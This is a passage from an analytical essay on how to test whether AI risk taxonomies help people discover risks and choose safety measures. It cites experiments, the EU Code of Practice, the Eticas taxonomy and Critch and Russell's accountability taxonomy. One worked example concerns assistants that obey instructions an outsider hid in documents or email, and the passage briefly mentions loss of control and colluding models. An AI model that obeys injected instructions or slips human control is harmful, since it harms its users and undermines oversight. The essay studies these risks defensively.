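The grid of actor, intent and timing lies between the two. The combinations next to the missing one suggest that an unreleased agent could harm people while pursuing an ordinary goal, as the sales agent does, and that checks at release would come too late. They don't suggest anything as precise as a density. Someone building a taxonomy can still imitate Mendeleev by writing down, before searching, what the neighbouring combinations imply about the missing one. If the risks found later don't have those features, the grid deserves little credit for finding them.

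Mendeleev's table could show that a known family of elements lacked a member, but not that a whole family was missing. It had no gap for argon, which Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay discovered in 1894, because chemists didn't know of any noble gases. Similarly, crossing questions reveals only combinations of answers to questions somebody has already asked. The Repository's causal taxonomy classifies risks by which single entity caused them, so none of its eight combinations draws attention to harm that two AI systems cause together when each is harmless alone. A good grid can also produce false leads. Mendeleev predicted elements that don't exist, including some lighter than hydrogen.

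### How to run a discovery test

A discovery test compares teams that use the taxonomy with teams that don't. The reviewer randomly assigns people of similar experience to teams and gives every team the same description of an AI system and the same amount of time. Half the teams also get the taxonomy.

The other teams also need the examples that usually come with a taxonomy, because the examples alone may give people ideas. The reviewer can give these teams the same examples in random order and without headings. A third group could get them in an arbitrary grid with as many boxes as the taxonomy has categories, since people may search more widely just because they feel they should fill every box. If the arbitrary grid works just as well, the choice of categories made no difference.

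Judges who don't know which team wrote what then merge differently worded versions of the same risk, remove everything on the baseline and decide which of the remaining risks are plausible. The results should include the number of distinct valid risks and false leads. Suppose teams with the taxonomy average nine valid risks and 30 false leads, while the others average seven and five. The taxonomy helped the teams find two more risks, but somebody had to read 25 more false leads. The extra reading would be worthwhile for a nuclear weapons laboratory, but perhaps not for a small company with a chatbot that recommends films.

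### Estimating what every team missed

The test shows what the teams found, and the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of what they missed. This is called capture–recapture, and it uses the formula for pooled lists from the previous section. Suppose two teams find 30 and 24 valid risks, with 18 in common. The estimated total is

30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

The teams found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different risks, which leaves about 4 of the estimated 40 still to be found. Their success rates lead to the same estimate. The first team found 18 of the second team's 24 risks, or 75%, and the second found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If the teams searched independently, the chance that both missed a given risk was 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.1, so they would have missed about 4 of the 40.

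Teams that use the same taxonomy don't search independently, because they share its blind spots. Suppose there are 20 more risks that the taxonomy gives neither team any reason to look for. The lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 40, but the true total is 60 and the teams have missed 24.

The estimate can be too low even without a shared taxonomy, because some risks are easier to notice than others. For example, if there are 40 obvious risks that each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 40 obscure ones that each team has a 20% chance of finding, each team finds 36 + 8 = 44 risks on average, and the two teams have about 32 + 2 = 34 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 57. The teams have found about 54 of the risks between them, so about three seem to be missing, but the true number is about 26.

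Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the judges fail to recognise three of the 18 shared risks because the teams worded them differently, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 48. The estimate will also be too high if one team's taxonomy directs it to accidents and the other's to misuse, because their lists will hardly overlap. A reviewer can make the teams less likely to miss the same risks by giving them different taxonomies, but each taxonomy should cover the whole subject. When the teams have similar backgrounds and aids, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

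### What experiments have compared

Researchers have rarely tested methods for anticipating harm from AI. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, noted that few empirical studies had evaluated the questionnaires and scorecards that organisations use for this purpose. Several controlled experiments help show whether a taxonomy reveals overlooked risks, but most compared one aid with another, and often both groups had categories to work with.

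*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing dividing questions. It describes a tool that uses an ethical matrix. As *ECHO* (2025) explains, the rows of this matrix list the people affected, the columns list problematic system behaviours, and each cell holds a possible harm. The tool wrote the beginning of a short story for every cell, for example about an applicant whom a hiring system had wrongly rejected. Crowd workers and the language model GPT-3 then completed the stories with possible harms. They gave 4,113 answers across five uses of AI, and only 7% were nonsense or didn't describe a harm.

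The columns combined four distinctions, two of which changed the mix of harms. The first was whether the system wrongly detected something or wrongly missed it. In content moderation, stories about missed toxic posts produced more harms to how groups are represented, while stories about wrongly flagged posts produced more lost resources and opportunities. This distinction clearly changed the mix there and in the monitoring of employees' messages, had a weaker effect in hiring and medical diagnosis, and had no detectable effect in lending. The second distinction, whether the story named a kind of harm such as financial strain, changed the mix in all five uses.

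The remaining two distinctions, whether the error was severe and whether it was repeated, quadrupled the number of columns but had no detectable effect on the kinds of harm people thought of. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the wording may have been too subtle, since a one-off error concerned "a post" and a repeated one "posts".

This is good evidence that a dividing question can redirect a search. It doesn't show that the matrix helped anyone find more risks, because everyone in the experiments used it. Nine professionals who reviewed the results said they found harms they wouldn't have thought of themselves, but nobody had asked them to write their own lists first. They also noted that the tool could save people from having to come up with ideas but leave them with the demanding work of reviewing them.

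Buçinca and colleagues also found that crowd workers and GPT-3 together covered more kinds of harm than either did alone. In content moderation, for example, they covered an average of about 18 kinds of harm for each group of people affected, compared with 14 for the crowd and 13 for GPT-3. But each source had completed every story three times, so the combined set had twice as many answers, which probably explains some of the gain. Tests of a taxonomy have the same problem if the teams using it get extra time to read it and keep having ideas while they do.

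Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, compared three aids for identifying the possible harms of applications built on language models. Their tool shows related incidents from the news and uses a language model to suggest possible harms. Forty-two Google employees first spent up to ten minutes listing the harms of an email summariser without help. They then listed the harms of a system that detects toxic text. For this task, 14 people used the full tool, 14 used a simpler version, and 14 used a guide that combined Microsoft's questions about harm with a taxonomy of 20 kinds of harm. Finally, all of them listed the harms of an article summariser without help.

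Between the first task and the last, the average number of harms rose by 2.42 with the full tool and 3.00 with the simpler version, but fell by 0.14 with the guide. The experiment can't establish whether the taxonomy failed. The full tool used the same taxonomy to label harms, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide's length tired three people who did worse afterwards. Nobody worked without any aid, so the experiment can't show how much practice or fatigue alone would have changed the numbers. Wang and colleagues say that they didn't intend to measure the effect of any single resource.

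Some participants called the taxonomy a "mental checklist". Others said they had adopted the tool's much shorter classification of uses as intended, high-stakes or misuse. A short list may be easier to remember once people stop using the tool, although these participants had also seen incidents and examples.

Seven raters judged the likelihood and severity of the harms without knowing which aid had produced them. The average ratings didn't change significantly, but this is weak evidence that the extra harms were as good as the rest, because the raters agreed only slightly (average kappas were 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity). The experiment also had no baseline of known risks, so a harm counted whether or not it was new.

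Analysts using Microsoft's STRIDE method, an older set of categories from computer security, look for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (falsely denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), 45 students in 22 teams looked for threats to a home-monitoring system. Twelve teams examined each component separately, and ten examined the interactions between components.

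| | Valid threats per team | False positives per team | Share of entries that were valid, averaged over teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 5.33 | 11.25 | 40% |
| Interactions | 5.90 | 9.50 | 43% |

The small differences weren't statistically significant. In the original experiment, with 110 students in larger teams, the order was reversed, with 14.3 valid threats for components and 11.6 for interactions. Both groups used STRIDE in both experiments, so the experiments can't show whether using its six categories is better than using no categories.

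People using a taxonomy can also produce many false leads. In the replication, the teams submitted 123 valid threats and 230 false ones. One team submitted 63 of the false ones, and some entries counted as false only because the students hadn't described them properly. The students also found few repudiation or privilege threats, although the method has a category for each. Mbaka and Tuma suspect that the students didn't understand how such attacks work, in which case the categories would have been little help to them.

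This kind of scoring wouldn't suit a test of whether a taxonomy reveals overlooked risks. The researchers marked entries against a prepared list of threats, so a valid threat missing from the list could count as an error.

The results also indicate how large a discovery test should be. A common rule of thumb for the number of teams needed in each group is

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between teams and δ is the difference the reviewer wants to be able to detect. It gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The standard deviations in the replication were about 3 and 4 valid threats. With σ = 3.5 and δ = 2, each group needs 49 teams. A test with 22 teams could easily miss a useful improvement.

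In Zhou and colleagues' second experiment, 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams to brainstorm the risks of a companion chatbot. They used the Futures Wheel, a method in which people repeatedly ask "what happens next?" to trace immediate consequences to more distant ones. Five teams started from a list of the practitioners' risks and six from a list by the network of language models. Teams with the network's list found 21.1 risks on average, compared with 15.6 for teams with the practitioners' list. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole difference came from later ones.

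Both lists used the same three headings (technical capability, human interaction and systemic impact), so the experiment tested only the examples under them. Zhou and colleagues counted and categorised the risks the teams identified but don't report having judges check them, so some of the additional ones may not be real risks.

Results for a chatbot may not carry over to more specialised systems. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops with 54 people, some with help from AI and some without. AI help improved the quality of the assessments for a companion chatbot but made little difference for a system that allocates donated kidneys. The paper suggests that current AI may be of limited use where deep expertise matters. A taxonomy could have the same limitation, so a reviewer should test it on the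 kind of system it is meant for.

None of these experiments separates the effect of a taxonomy from the effect of the prompts and examples used with it. Taxonomies plausibly help people find more risks, but this is still untested.

### Did a taxonomy discover multi-agent risk?

The history of a category can sometimes show whether a risk was discovered before or after it was classified. Interacting programs caused harm long before there was an AI risk category for it. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers' pricing programs had raised the price of a book about flies to more than $23 million on Amazon. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other set its price at 0.998 times the first's, so both prices rose by about 27% each round.

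Critch and Russell's taxonomy, unlike Yampolskiy's, has a place for harm from several AI systems whose makers want different things. Critch had already published a story about such harm, the "production web", in 2021. The taxonomy may have made the gap easier to explain, but at least Critch already knew about the risk.

The AI Risk Repository's subdomain for multi-agent risks also seems to have followed the research. The first version, in 2024, had no such subdomain. The Repository added one in 2025, after Lewis Hammond and colleagues published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* in February of that year. The subdomain's definition, given in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes conflict, collusion, selection pressures, security vulnerabilities and a lack of shared information, all of which Hammond and colleagues had discussed.

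But part of Hammond and colleagues' research was itself classification, since they divided failures by the agents' incentives. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude by cooperating in ways that harm other people. A reader who knew only about conflict could have found the other two failures by working through the incentives.

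*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) first developed scenarios, including some about electricity grids and social welfare, and then built its taxonomy from them. Its conclusion describes these risks as largely overlooked until then. The paper appeared ten months after Hammond and colleagues' report, so whether that claim holds depends heavily on which earlier work it is compared with and how closely its scenarios match earlier ones.

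Experts also disagree about whether multi-agent risk is a separate risk. One survey participant called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks". Suppose several banks' AI systems copy one another's lending decisions and spread a bias against one neighbourhood. This counts as discrimination, a known risk, if the baseline is sorted by kind of harm, but it may well count as new if the baseline is sorted by cause. Whoever runs a discovery test should decide how to sort the baseline before the judges see any results.

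### Recording discoveries and directing searches

Zhou and colleagues call existing risk taxonomies "largely retrospective", because they organise known risks and do little to help people anticipate new ones. The multi-agent category mostly supports this view, because people had seen programs interact badly, written stories about it and studied it before the Repository included it.

Defenders of taxonomies can reply that a category affects where people look next. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) limits its analysis to failures that arise between two or more agents, and treats the failures of single agents as background. Its researchers are therefore more likely to notice, for example, two companies' purchasing agents misleading each other. Having a category for multi-agent risks also allowed Slattery and colleagues to show how rarely other documents cover them. Slattery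 and colleagues suggest that future taxonomies may need to expand their coverage as such risks are identified.

Using a taxonomy to focus a search on some risks leaves less attention for others. The 2026 report on multi-agent systems covers interactions between agents and people in less depth, so it may miss a risk that starts with a confused employee. La Malfa and colleagues' generated scenarios missed geopolitical risks for a similar reason.

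These views are compatible, since a taxonomy can record one discovery and help people make the next. The history supports the sceptics' account of where the multi-agent category came from, and the AHA! experiments support the defenders' claim that dividing questions influence what people find. We don't yet know whether people find more valid new risks with a taxonomy than they would in the same time without one.

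Until someone runs that test, a builder can at least record each risk they credit to the taxonomy, along with the date and author of the earliest description they can find anywhere. If that description is older than the taxonomy, the builder can claim to have drawn attention to the risk but not to have discovered it.

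## Testing whether a taxonomy points to safety measures

If a hospital notices that its nurses no longer check an AI assistant's doses, it could retrain the nurses, plant a few wrong doses to keep them alert, or have a pharmacist approve every prescription. A taxonomy passes the intervention test if knowing the risk's category helps the hospital choose among these measures.

### When to split a category

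Two risks belong in separate categories if different safety measures suit them, and otherwise in the same one. Goh and colleagues at GovTech Singapore, who proposed this rule, argue that splitting risks that share a measure makes a taxonomy more complicated and harder to maintain for little benefit.

Suppose one fraudster clones a grandson's voice to ask for bail money, and another clones a director's voice to order a bank transfer. The victims and the sums differ, but calling back on a known number would stop both frauds, so they belong in the same category. If a third fraudster has first taken over the grandson's phone number, calling back would only reach the fraudster. The family needs another check, such as a question only the grandson could answer, so this fraud needs its own category.

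GovTech's own taxonomy uses "measure" in a broad sense. It divides hateful content by severity because discriminatory language may lead to a warning, while hate speech may lead to an immediate ban. It also divides specialised advice into medical, legal and financial advice, mainly so that testers can skip tests that don't fit a product. For example, a biology tutor has to discuss medical topics, so testers don't need to check whether it refuses to. A general chatbot might handle all three kinds of advice by referring the user to a professional, so that only the tests differ. The rule therefore works best if "measure" includes tests and penalties as well as technical fixes.

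The right categories also depend on who will act. If a hospital buys a dosing assistant and can't change the model, its only safeguard against wrong doses may be a second check by a pharmacist. It needs only one category for wrong doses, whether they come from poor training data or a badly written instruction. The developer needs two because it can fix either cause. New measures can also make it necessary to separate risks that were previously merged, so anyone who merges risks should keep the original descriptions.

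### What a classification is worth

A simple calculation shows how much a classification can improve the choice of measures. Suppose a company runs AI assistants for many clients and expects 100 incidents next year if it does nothing. In 70 of them, an assistant would obey instructions that an outsider had hidden in a document or email. The other 30 would be the assistant's own mistakes. Measure A, a filter for hidden instructions, would always prevent the first kind of incident, and measure B, human review, would always prevent the second. Neither would prevent the other kind, and the company can afford only one measure per deployment.

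| How the company sorts its deployments | Expected incidents in each group | Best measure for each group | Incidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 70 A + 30 B | A | 70 |
| Did the deployment begin on a prime-numbered day? | 21 A + 9 B; 49 A + 21 B | A; A | 70 |
| Does the assistant read email from outside? | 60 A + 10 B; 10 A + 20 B | A; B | 80 |
| A perfect question | 70 A; 30 B | A; B | 100 |

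The prime-number split, adapted from Critch and Russell's example, doesn't help because the starting day is unrelated to the cause of an incident. Both groups keep the same 70/30 mix, so A remains the best choice in each. The email question separates the causes imperfectly, but well enough to make B the better choice in the second group.

In general, write n(g,m) for the number of incidents in group g that measure m would prevent. The classification is worth

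Σ_g max_m n(g,m) − max_m Σ_g n(g,m).

The first term is the number of incidents the company prevents by choosing the best measure for each group, and the second is the number it prevents by choosing the best single measure for everyone. For the question about email, the value is (60 + 20) − 70 = 10 incidents.

A classification can be informative and still have no value by this formula, because a category passes the intervention test only if it changes which measure is best. Suppose one group had contained 40 A and 5 B incidents, and the other 30 A and 25 B. The share of A incidents would have been 89% in the first group and 55% in the second. Knowing a deployment's group would improve predictions about it, which is what Hempel wanted from a category. But A would be the best measure in both groups, so the company would still prevent 70 incidents.

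The calculation also assumes that staff sort the deployments correctly. Suppose they mistakenly put a fifth of each email group into the other. The group labelled "reads outside email" then contains 50 A + 12 B, and the other contains 20 A + 18 B. If the company still uses A in the first group and B in the second, it prevents 50 + 18 = 68 incidents, two fewer than with no classification. Poor agreement between the people who apply a taxonomy can therefore make an otherwise useful classification worse than none.

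The company must also know the category before the harm occurs. Even a perfect sorting of last year's incidents by whether A or B would have prevented them doesn't tell an engineer which measure to install next. An engineer can find out when installing an assistant whether it will read outside email, but people usually learn whether a harm was intentional only after investigating it. Categories that depend on an investigation can still help a company estimate next year's mix of incidents or decide who owes compensation. They can't help it choose a safeguard for a particular deployment unless something visible beforehand predicts them.

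So far every incident has counted equally. In the next table, an A incident counts as one unit of harm and each B incident counts as more. The figures are units of harm prevented.

| Harm from each B incident | No classification | Sorted by email | Perfect question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 120 | 160 |
| 10 | 300 | 300 | 370 |

If a B incident does three times as much harm as an A incident, the question about email becomes more valuable. Without it, the company would use measure B everywhere and prevent 90 units of harm. Sorting by the answer prevents another 30. If a B incident does ten times as much harm, the question adds nothing, because measure B is then better even for the group with 60 A incidents and 10 B incidents. A reviewer therefore can't judge a classification from incident counts alone.

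### Present harms and rare catastrophes

Severity is also the main reason to question Goh and colleagues' advice to concentrate on concrete, present-day harms. Their example of an urgent risk is a chatbot that gives unqualified medical advice, which can injure a user immediately and have serious consequences for the organisation. But if a disaster would do a million times as much harm as an ordinary incident and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, its expected annual harm equals that of 100 ordinary incidents, as many as the company in the example expects in a year. A taxonomy based on incident reports would have no category for such a disaster until it happened.

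The weakness of this argument is that the probability is a guess. If the chance is one in a million, the expected harm falls to that of a single incident. A small organisation that gave every imaginable disaster its own category could spend its whole budget on risks whose probabilities are guesses.

The split-or-merge rule partly resolves this, because it makes the answer depend on what the user can do. An agency with a chatbot for tax questions can do little to stop people from losing control of an advanced model, apart from choosing a different supplier, so a separate category would change very little for the agency. The model's developer can delay its release, restrict access to it or protect it from theft, so the developer needs the category even if the probability of losing control is low and uncertain. The developer also has to plan in advance, because a catastrophe may leave no chance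 to learn from the first case.

Goh and colleagues accept part of this. They write that tests of finished applications should complement developers' evaluations of advanced models, and warn that their approach could shift the burden away from those developers. Their advice is sound for a public agency's chatbot, as long as someone else is responsible for the risks the advice leaves out.

### The four risks in the EU's Code of Practice

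The European Union has given that responsibility to the companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Its AI Act sets their duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes a way to meet them. The part of the Code on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is the work of independent experts whom the Commission appointed. It names four systemic risks that a provider must always assess:

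- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Whether a risk is on this list affects what a provider must do. For each of the four listed risks, the provider must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. For any other systemic risk, it may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. It must also describe in advance which safeguards each tier would require, and it may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. A company that had planned to study manipulation only after receiving complaints would therefore have to start earlier.

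The categories have much less influence on the choice of safeguard. The chapter gives one list of example safeguards for all four risks, including filtering training data, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. But these would not all help with every risk. Removing research on pathogens from the training data might make a model less useful to someone planning a biological attack, but it would do little to stop the model from manipulating voters. The split-or-merge rule therefore justifies separating these two risks, but each provider has to work out which safeguards suit each one.

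This flexibility is reasonable while developers are still learning which safeguards work, but it means a reviewer has to check a provider's documents to see whether the categories guide its choices. If the provider describes the same safeguards in the same words under all four headings of its report, the categories may not have affected its decisions.

### Risks and the mechanisms that auditors test

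A category is often too broad to suggest a safety measure because the same harm can happen in several ways. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) separates each risk from its mechanisms, the ways it can occur. It criticizes other lists for mixing harms ("discriminatory outcomes"), mechanisms ("dataset bias") and causes ("lack of team diversity"). An auditor needs to tell these apart to decide what to measure, where to look and what to recommend.

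Their taxonomy has 70 subcategories in 10 categories. Their rule for dividing risks is much like Goh and colleagues', but it uses test methods instead of safeguards. They split a risk if testing it would take two different methods, and merge risks that auditors would always test together. The two rules can divide risks differently. Suppose an auditor submits identical job applications under male and female names and finds that a hiring tool favors the men. The same test reveals the bias whether it comes from the training data or from a recruiter's settings, but the employer needs a different repair for each.

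The main worked example is the leakage of personal information. This can happen through mechanisms such as disclosure, where someone enters personal data into a conversation and the model later reveals it to another person, and memorisation, where the model repeats personal data from its training. An employer could reduce disclosure by keeping sensitive records out of conversations, but this would not stop the model from repeating memorised data. The mechanism is therefore a better guide to safety measures than the category "leakage".

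Galdon Clavell and colleagues work through disclosure from its definition to its grade, using published results for a 2023 version of GPT-4 from DecodingTrust, a public set of tests. When the prompt contained no example of a model revealing an email address, the model revealed none. With one example it revealed the address in 51% of trials, and with three examples in 84%. On a severity scale from 0 to 5, these results score 1, 4 and 5. The worst score determines the grade, which is E, the lowest. Averaging the results to 45% would have hidden the fact that the model leaked only when the prompt contained an example. That pattern might lead a company to try a filter that blocks such examples, whereas a model that leaked without them would need a different measure.

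Memorisation reaches the top severity at a rate of 30%, compared with 60% for disclosure. Its scale is stricter because people may not know that a model has memorised their data, while someone who enters data into a conversation is somewhat aware of the exposure. The thresholds are judgements, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe them as a first attempt.

All three authors work for Eticas, which sells audits and so has a commercial interest in the paper's central argument, that naming a risk is easy and testing for it is hard. The argument may well be right. But Eticas publishes the broader categories and 32 of the subcategories while keeping most of the mechanisms and thresholds private, so outsiders can check the argument only on the examples it has chosen to publish. The paper shows that a team can get from a category to a grade, but it doesn't report that anyone withdrew a product,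 repaired it or bought a different one because of the grade.

### Lists of measures and lists of laws

A taxonomy builder can start by classifying safety measures instead of adding tests to a list of risks. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 documents and sorted them into four categories: governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, and transparency and accountability. The categories have 23 subcategories, such as staged deployment and whistleblower protection. Only 16 measures didn't fit, including "avoiding hype" and "safety culture", which are hard to turn into a specific action.

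The team, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology like the AI Risk Repository, had tried grouping measures by the risk they address. It found that more measures fit when it grouped them by the AI system's life cycle and by whether they were technical or social. This is understandable, since many measures suit almost any risk. The two largest subcategories, testing and auditing (127 measures) and risk management (125), make up 30% of the total. Nearly every risk calls for some testing and some management, so recommending both doesn't help anyone decide whether two risks belong in separate categories.

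Saeri and colleagues call linking measures to risks "a critical next step". They can start from seven of the 13 documents, which make such links explicitly. One, for example, links a system for checking an AI's alignment to the risk that the AI pursues goals that conflict with human ones. Those seven documents contain 539 of the 831 measures, but may not link every one to a risk. Two more documents imply links, and four have none.

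Even a complete set of links would not show which measure to choose. Saeri and colleagues didn't evaluate how well the measures work, what they cost or how they affect one another. In the example of the AI assistants, the company could learn from their taxonomy that filters and human review exist, but not that the filter would prevent 70 incidents and the review 30.

Laws and policies could provide another link, since they tell people what to do. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (April 2026) describes a project that mapped over 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of AI risks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which maintains the collection of documents, worked on it with the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the Repository. A language model rated how well each document covers each of the Repository's 24 subdomains.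 Security vulnerabilities, privacy and lack of transparency were among the subdomains covered by the most documents, while multi-agent risks, AI welfare and the concentration of power were among those covered by the fewest.

A legislator who sees that hardly any documents cover multi-agent risks might look into rules for them. But the ratings are rough. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the language model tends to find coverage wherever a document uses governance language. It also warns that most of the documents are from the United States and many are only proposals. Its *MIT AI Governance Map* adds that a systematic validation is still under way. For an earlier pilot, CSET reports a comparison of five language models with six human reviewers, but on only six documents.

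A document can also mention a risk without including any measures to reduce it. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, tried to measure this by scoring 21 laws, policies and similar instruments against 29 kinds of risk. A score of 0 meant that the instrument ignored the risk, 1 that it mentioned the risk, 2 that it included some provisions to reduce it, and 3 that it also included enforcement. The average score was 0.64, and in nearly nine in ten combinations of instrument and risk, the instrument either ignored the risk or addressed it in language with no practical force.

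The scale suits an intervention test because it separates naming a risk from acting on it. The average is less informative. A strict, well-enforced law against one risk would score 3 on that risk and 0 on the other 28, averaging about 0.1, but it might prevent more harm than a broad declaration that mentions all 29 risks and averages 1.

*Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes the MIT group's website, where a user can choose a subdomain and see the relevant risks, incidents and governance documents side by side. This may save a policymaker hours of searching, but users have to work out for themselves how the items are connected. A hospital, for example, can't yet use the website to look up which safeguard suits which kind of error. In April 2026, the group was still exploring a systematic link between its taxonomies of risks and measures.

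### Evidence that a category changed a decision

The clearest report of a practical effect comes from GovTech's pilot. Goh and colleagues used their taxonomy to write 1,600 basic test prompts, then applied attack templates to produce 33,600 harder ones. They tested two chatbots that the public would soon use. They say the results revealed risks early enough for the development teams to deal with them before release, and that stakeholders, who had at first worried about attacks, became more confident in the chatbots' safety. This is encouraging, but Goh and colleagues are evaluating their own taxonomy, and they don't identify any repair that depended on its categories. A similar number of varied prompts written without the categories might have exposed the same weaknesses.

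A reviewer could test this by giving safety managers descriptions of planned AI deployments and asking them to choose one measure for each from a fixed list, within a fixed budget. Half of the managers would also see each deployment's category in the taxonomy. Independent experts would decide beforehand which measure is best in each case. The descriptions should contain only what people would know before any harm occurred. Both groups should get the same explanation of the measures, because otherwise the effect of a taxonomy's accompanying advice could be mistaken for the effect of its categories.

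The results should show whether decisions improved as well as whether they changed, because a taxonomy may change many decisions but help very little. If the category changes 20 choices out of 100, making 12 better and 8 worse, the net gain is only four good decisions.

An organisation that can't run an experiment can record whether a taxonomy changes its choice of safety measures. Before classifying a risk, the team writes down which measure it intends to use and why. It then classifies the risk, chooses again and notes any difference. Teams may exaggerate how much a taxonomy helped them, especially if they built it, but a dated record is better evidence than their memory of the decision.

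### When categories suggest the wrong action

A category can lead to a worse decision if its name suggests the wrong remedy. The AI researcher David Krueger objected to "accident" for roughly this reason in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post from January 2023. He thinks most of the risk of an AI catastrophe is structural, like climate change, which results from many people's ordinary decisions rather than one person's malice or mistake. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and negligently, and sees the same pattern in other people's disaster scenarios, where developers race one another and find excuses for neglecting safety.

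If Krueger is right, a government that files these dangers under "accident" may pay for research on reliable systems and neglect the competition that leads companies to release unreliable ones. The reply is that the distinction still matters, because better methods of controlling AI would help a developer who wants to avoid a catastrophe but would not stop somebody who wants to cause one. A taxonomy's builder can keep the distinction without the misleading word by using "the developer did not intend the outcome" as the category and recording separately whether the developer was negligent and what pressures it faced. The builder can also show the label alone to a few readers and ask what remedy they would expect. If most say "better engineering" for a category that includes negligence, the label needs to change.

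Checklists can also lead a team that has tested every category to conclude that its product is safe. Goh and colleagues warn that even a perfect score doesn't mean there is no risk, since their tests cover only some of the ways people might attack a chatbot. But a checklist helps busy people remember risks they already know about, and dropping it would not help them think of new ones. It is better to keep the list and reserve some time for work outside it. The European Commission's chapter does this by requiring open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and a search for systemic risks beyond the four it names. Showing which items nobody has tested also helps. Eticas, for example, lists a third mechanism of leakage, in which one customer's data reaches another, and leaves a visible gap where the test should be.

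Legal categories can also become outdated while companies still have to follow them. Goh and colleagues nevertheless recommend basing definitions on the law where possible, so that "hateful content", for example, covers the groups that a country's discrimination law protects. A company can then defend its definition and plan around a rule that doesn't change every month. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter recommended regular updates, for example every two years, with emergency changes only in rare cases. They were also concerned about the threshold for the strictest duties, a training run of 10²⁵ computing operations. A handful of models met it when the Act passed, but by some estimates hundreds would within a few years.

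The wording of a legal category partly determines how quickly it becomes outdated. Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that the major regulations predate the widespread use of AI agents. Yet the EU chapter's list of possible sources of risk includes models that operate autonomously, use tools or collude with other models, all of which can apply to agents. A rule that describes what a system can do is likely to last longer than one that names a type of product. When categories change, an organisation can record which version it used, as Eticas does. Eticas has since broadened and renamed its category for leaked personal information, but the old identifier leads to the new one, so people can still interpret earlier audits.

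Finally, some risks need several measures at once. Uuk and colleagues found that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. Staged access to a model, for instance, does little good unless someone monitors the early users and the company can withdraw access when it finds a problem. A table that assigns one measure to each category would not show that these measures depend on each other.

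The same arithmetic applies if the company compares packages of measures instead of single ones. With two measures, it can choose neither, A, B or both. With eight, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible packages, so in practice it would compare a few sensible ones. In the AI assistant example, a company that could apply both A and B in every deployment would prevent all 100 incidents without classifying anything. The question about email is useful only because money or staff are limited, or because a measure has a drawback, such as a human review that delays urgent work. A reviewer who wants to know what a taxonomy adds to safety decisions should therefore find out which measures its users have reason not to apply everywhere.

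## A full worked judgement: the accountability taxonomy of 2023

Critch and Russell sorted societal harms by accountability because they thought it would help people decide where to look for emerging risks and which policies might reduce them. Their taxonomy should therefore pass both the discovery test and the intervention test. It also had to explain the danger to outsiders, since Critch presented the paper partly as a response to calls for more detailed accounts of how AI could go wrong.

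The taxonomy covers only harm that AI technology brings about on the scale of a society. Critch and Russell base this condition on a draft framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which separates harm to individuals from harm to society and to large systems, such as financial markets. They also count harm to individuals if it is widespread enough, but they give no threshold. One voice-cloning fraud is clearly outside the scope, and a million in a year would probably be inside it.

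### Five questions and six types

The taxonomy is a chain of yes/no questions like the one about the self-driving car.

| Question | Answer that ends the chain | Type | Story or example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | No | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Employers and police use an algorithm that predicts arrests. People it flags can't find work, some steal, and their arrests seem to confirm the predictions. |
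| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | No | 2. Bigger than expected | A free chatbot advises groups of friends to get away from what stresses them, and many quit their jobs or colleges together. |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | No | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant gets better feedback when it makes users nervous, so people gradually learn to distrust one another. |
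| Did they intend to harm anyone? | No | 4. Willful indifference | A company gains users by causing problems that only its products solve. Employees object, but the company carries on. |
| Were they mainly state actors? | No | 5. Criminal weaponization | Somebody alters a delivery drone to carry explosives. |
| | Yes | 6. State weaponization | Drone warfare between states escalates into mass killing. |

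The chatbot and the email assistant show the difference between "bigger" and "worse". The chatbot's creators tested it for six months, and the test users were satisfied. They then released it for free, and more than half of people in their twenties came to use it. The test hadn't included groups of friends, who take advice more seriously when they all receive it. The email assistant's maker already had over a billion users and expected a large effect, but it wrongly expected that effect to be good.

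### Why diffuse responsibility comes first

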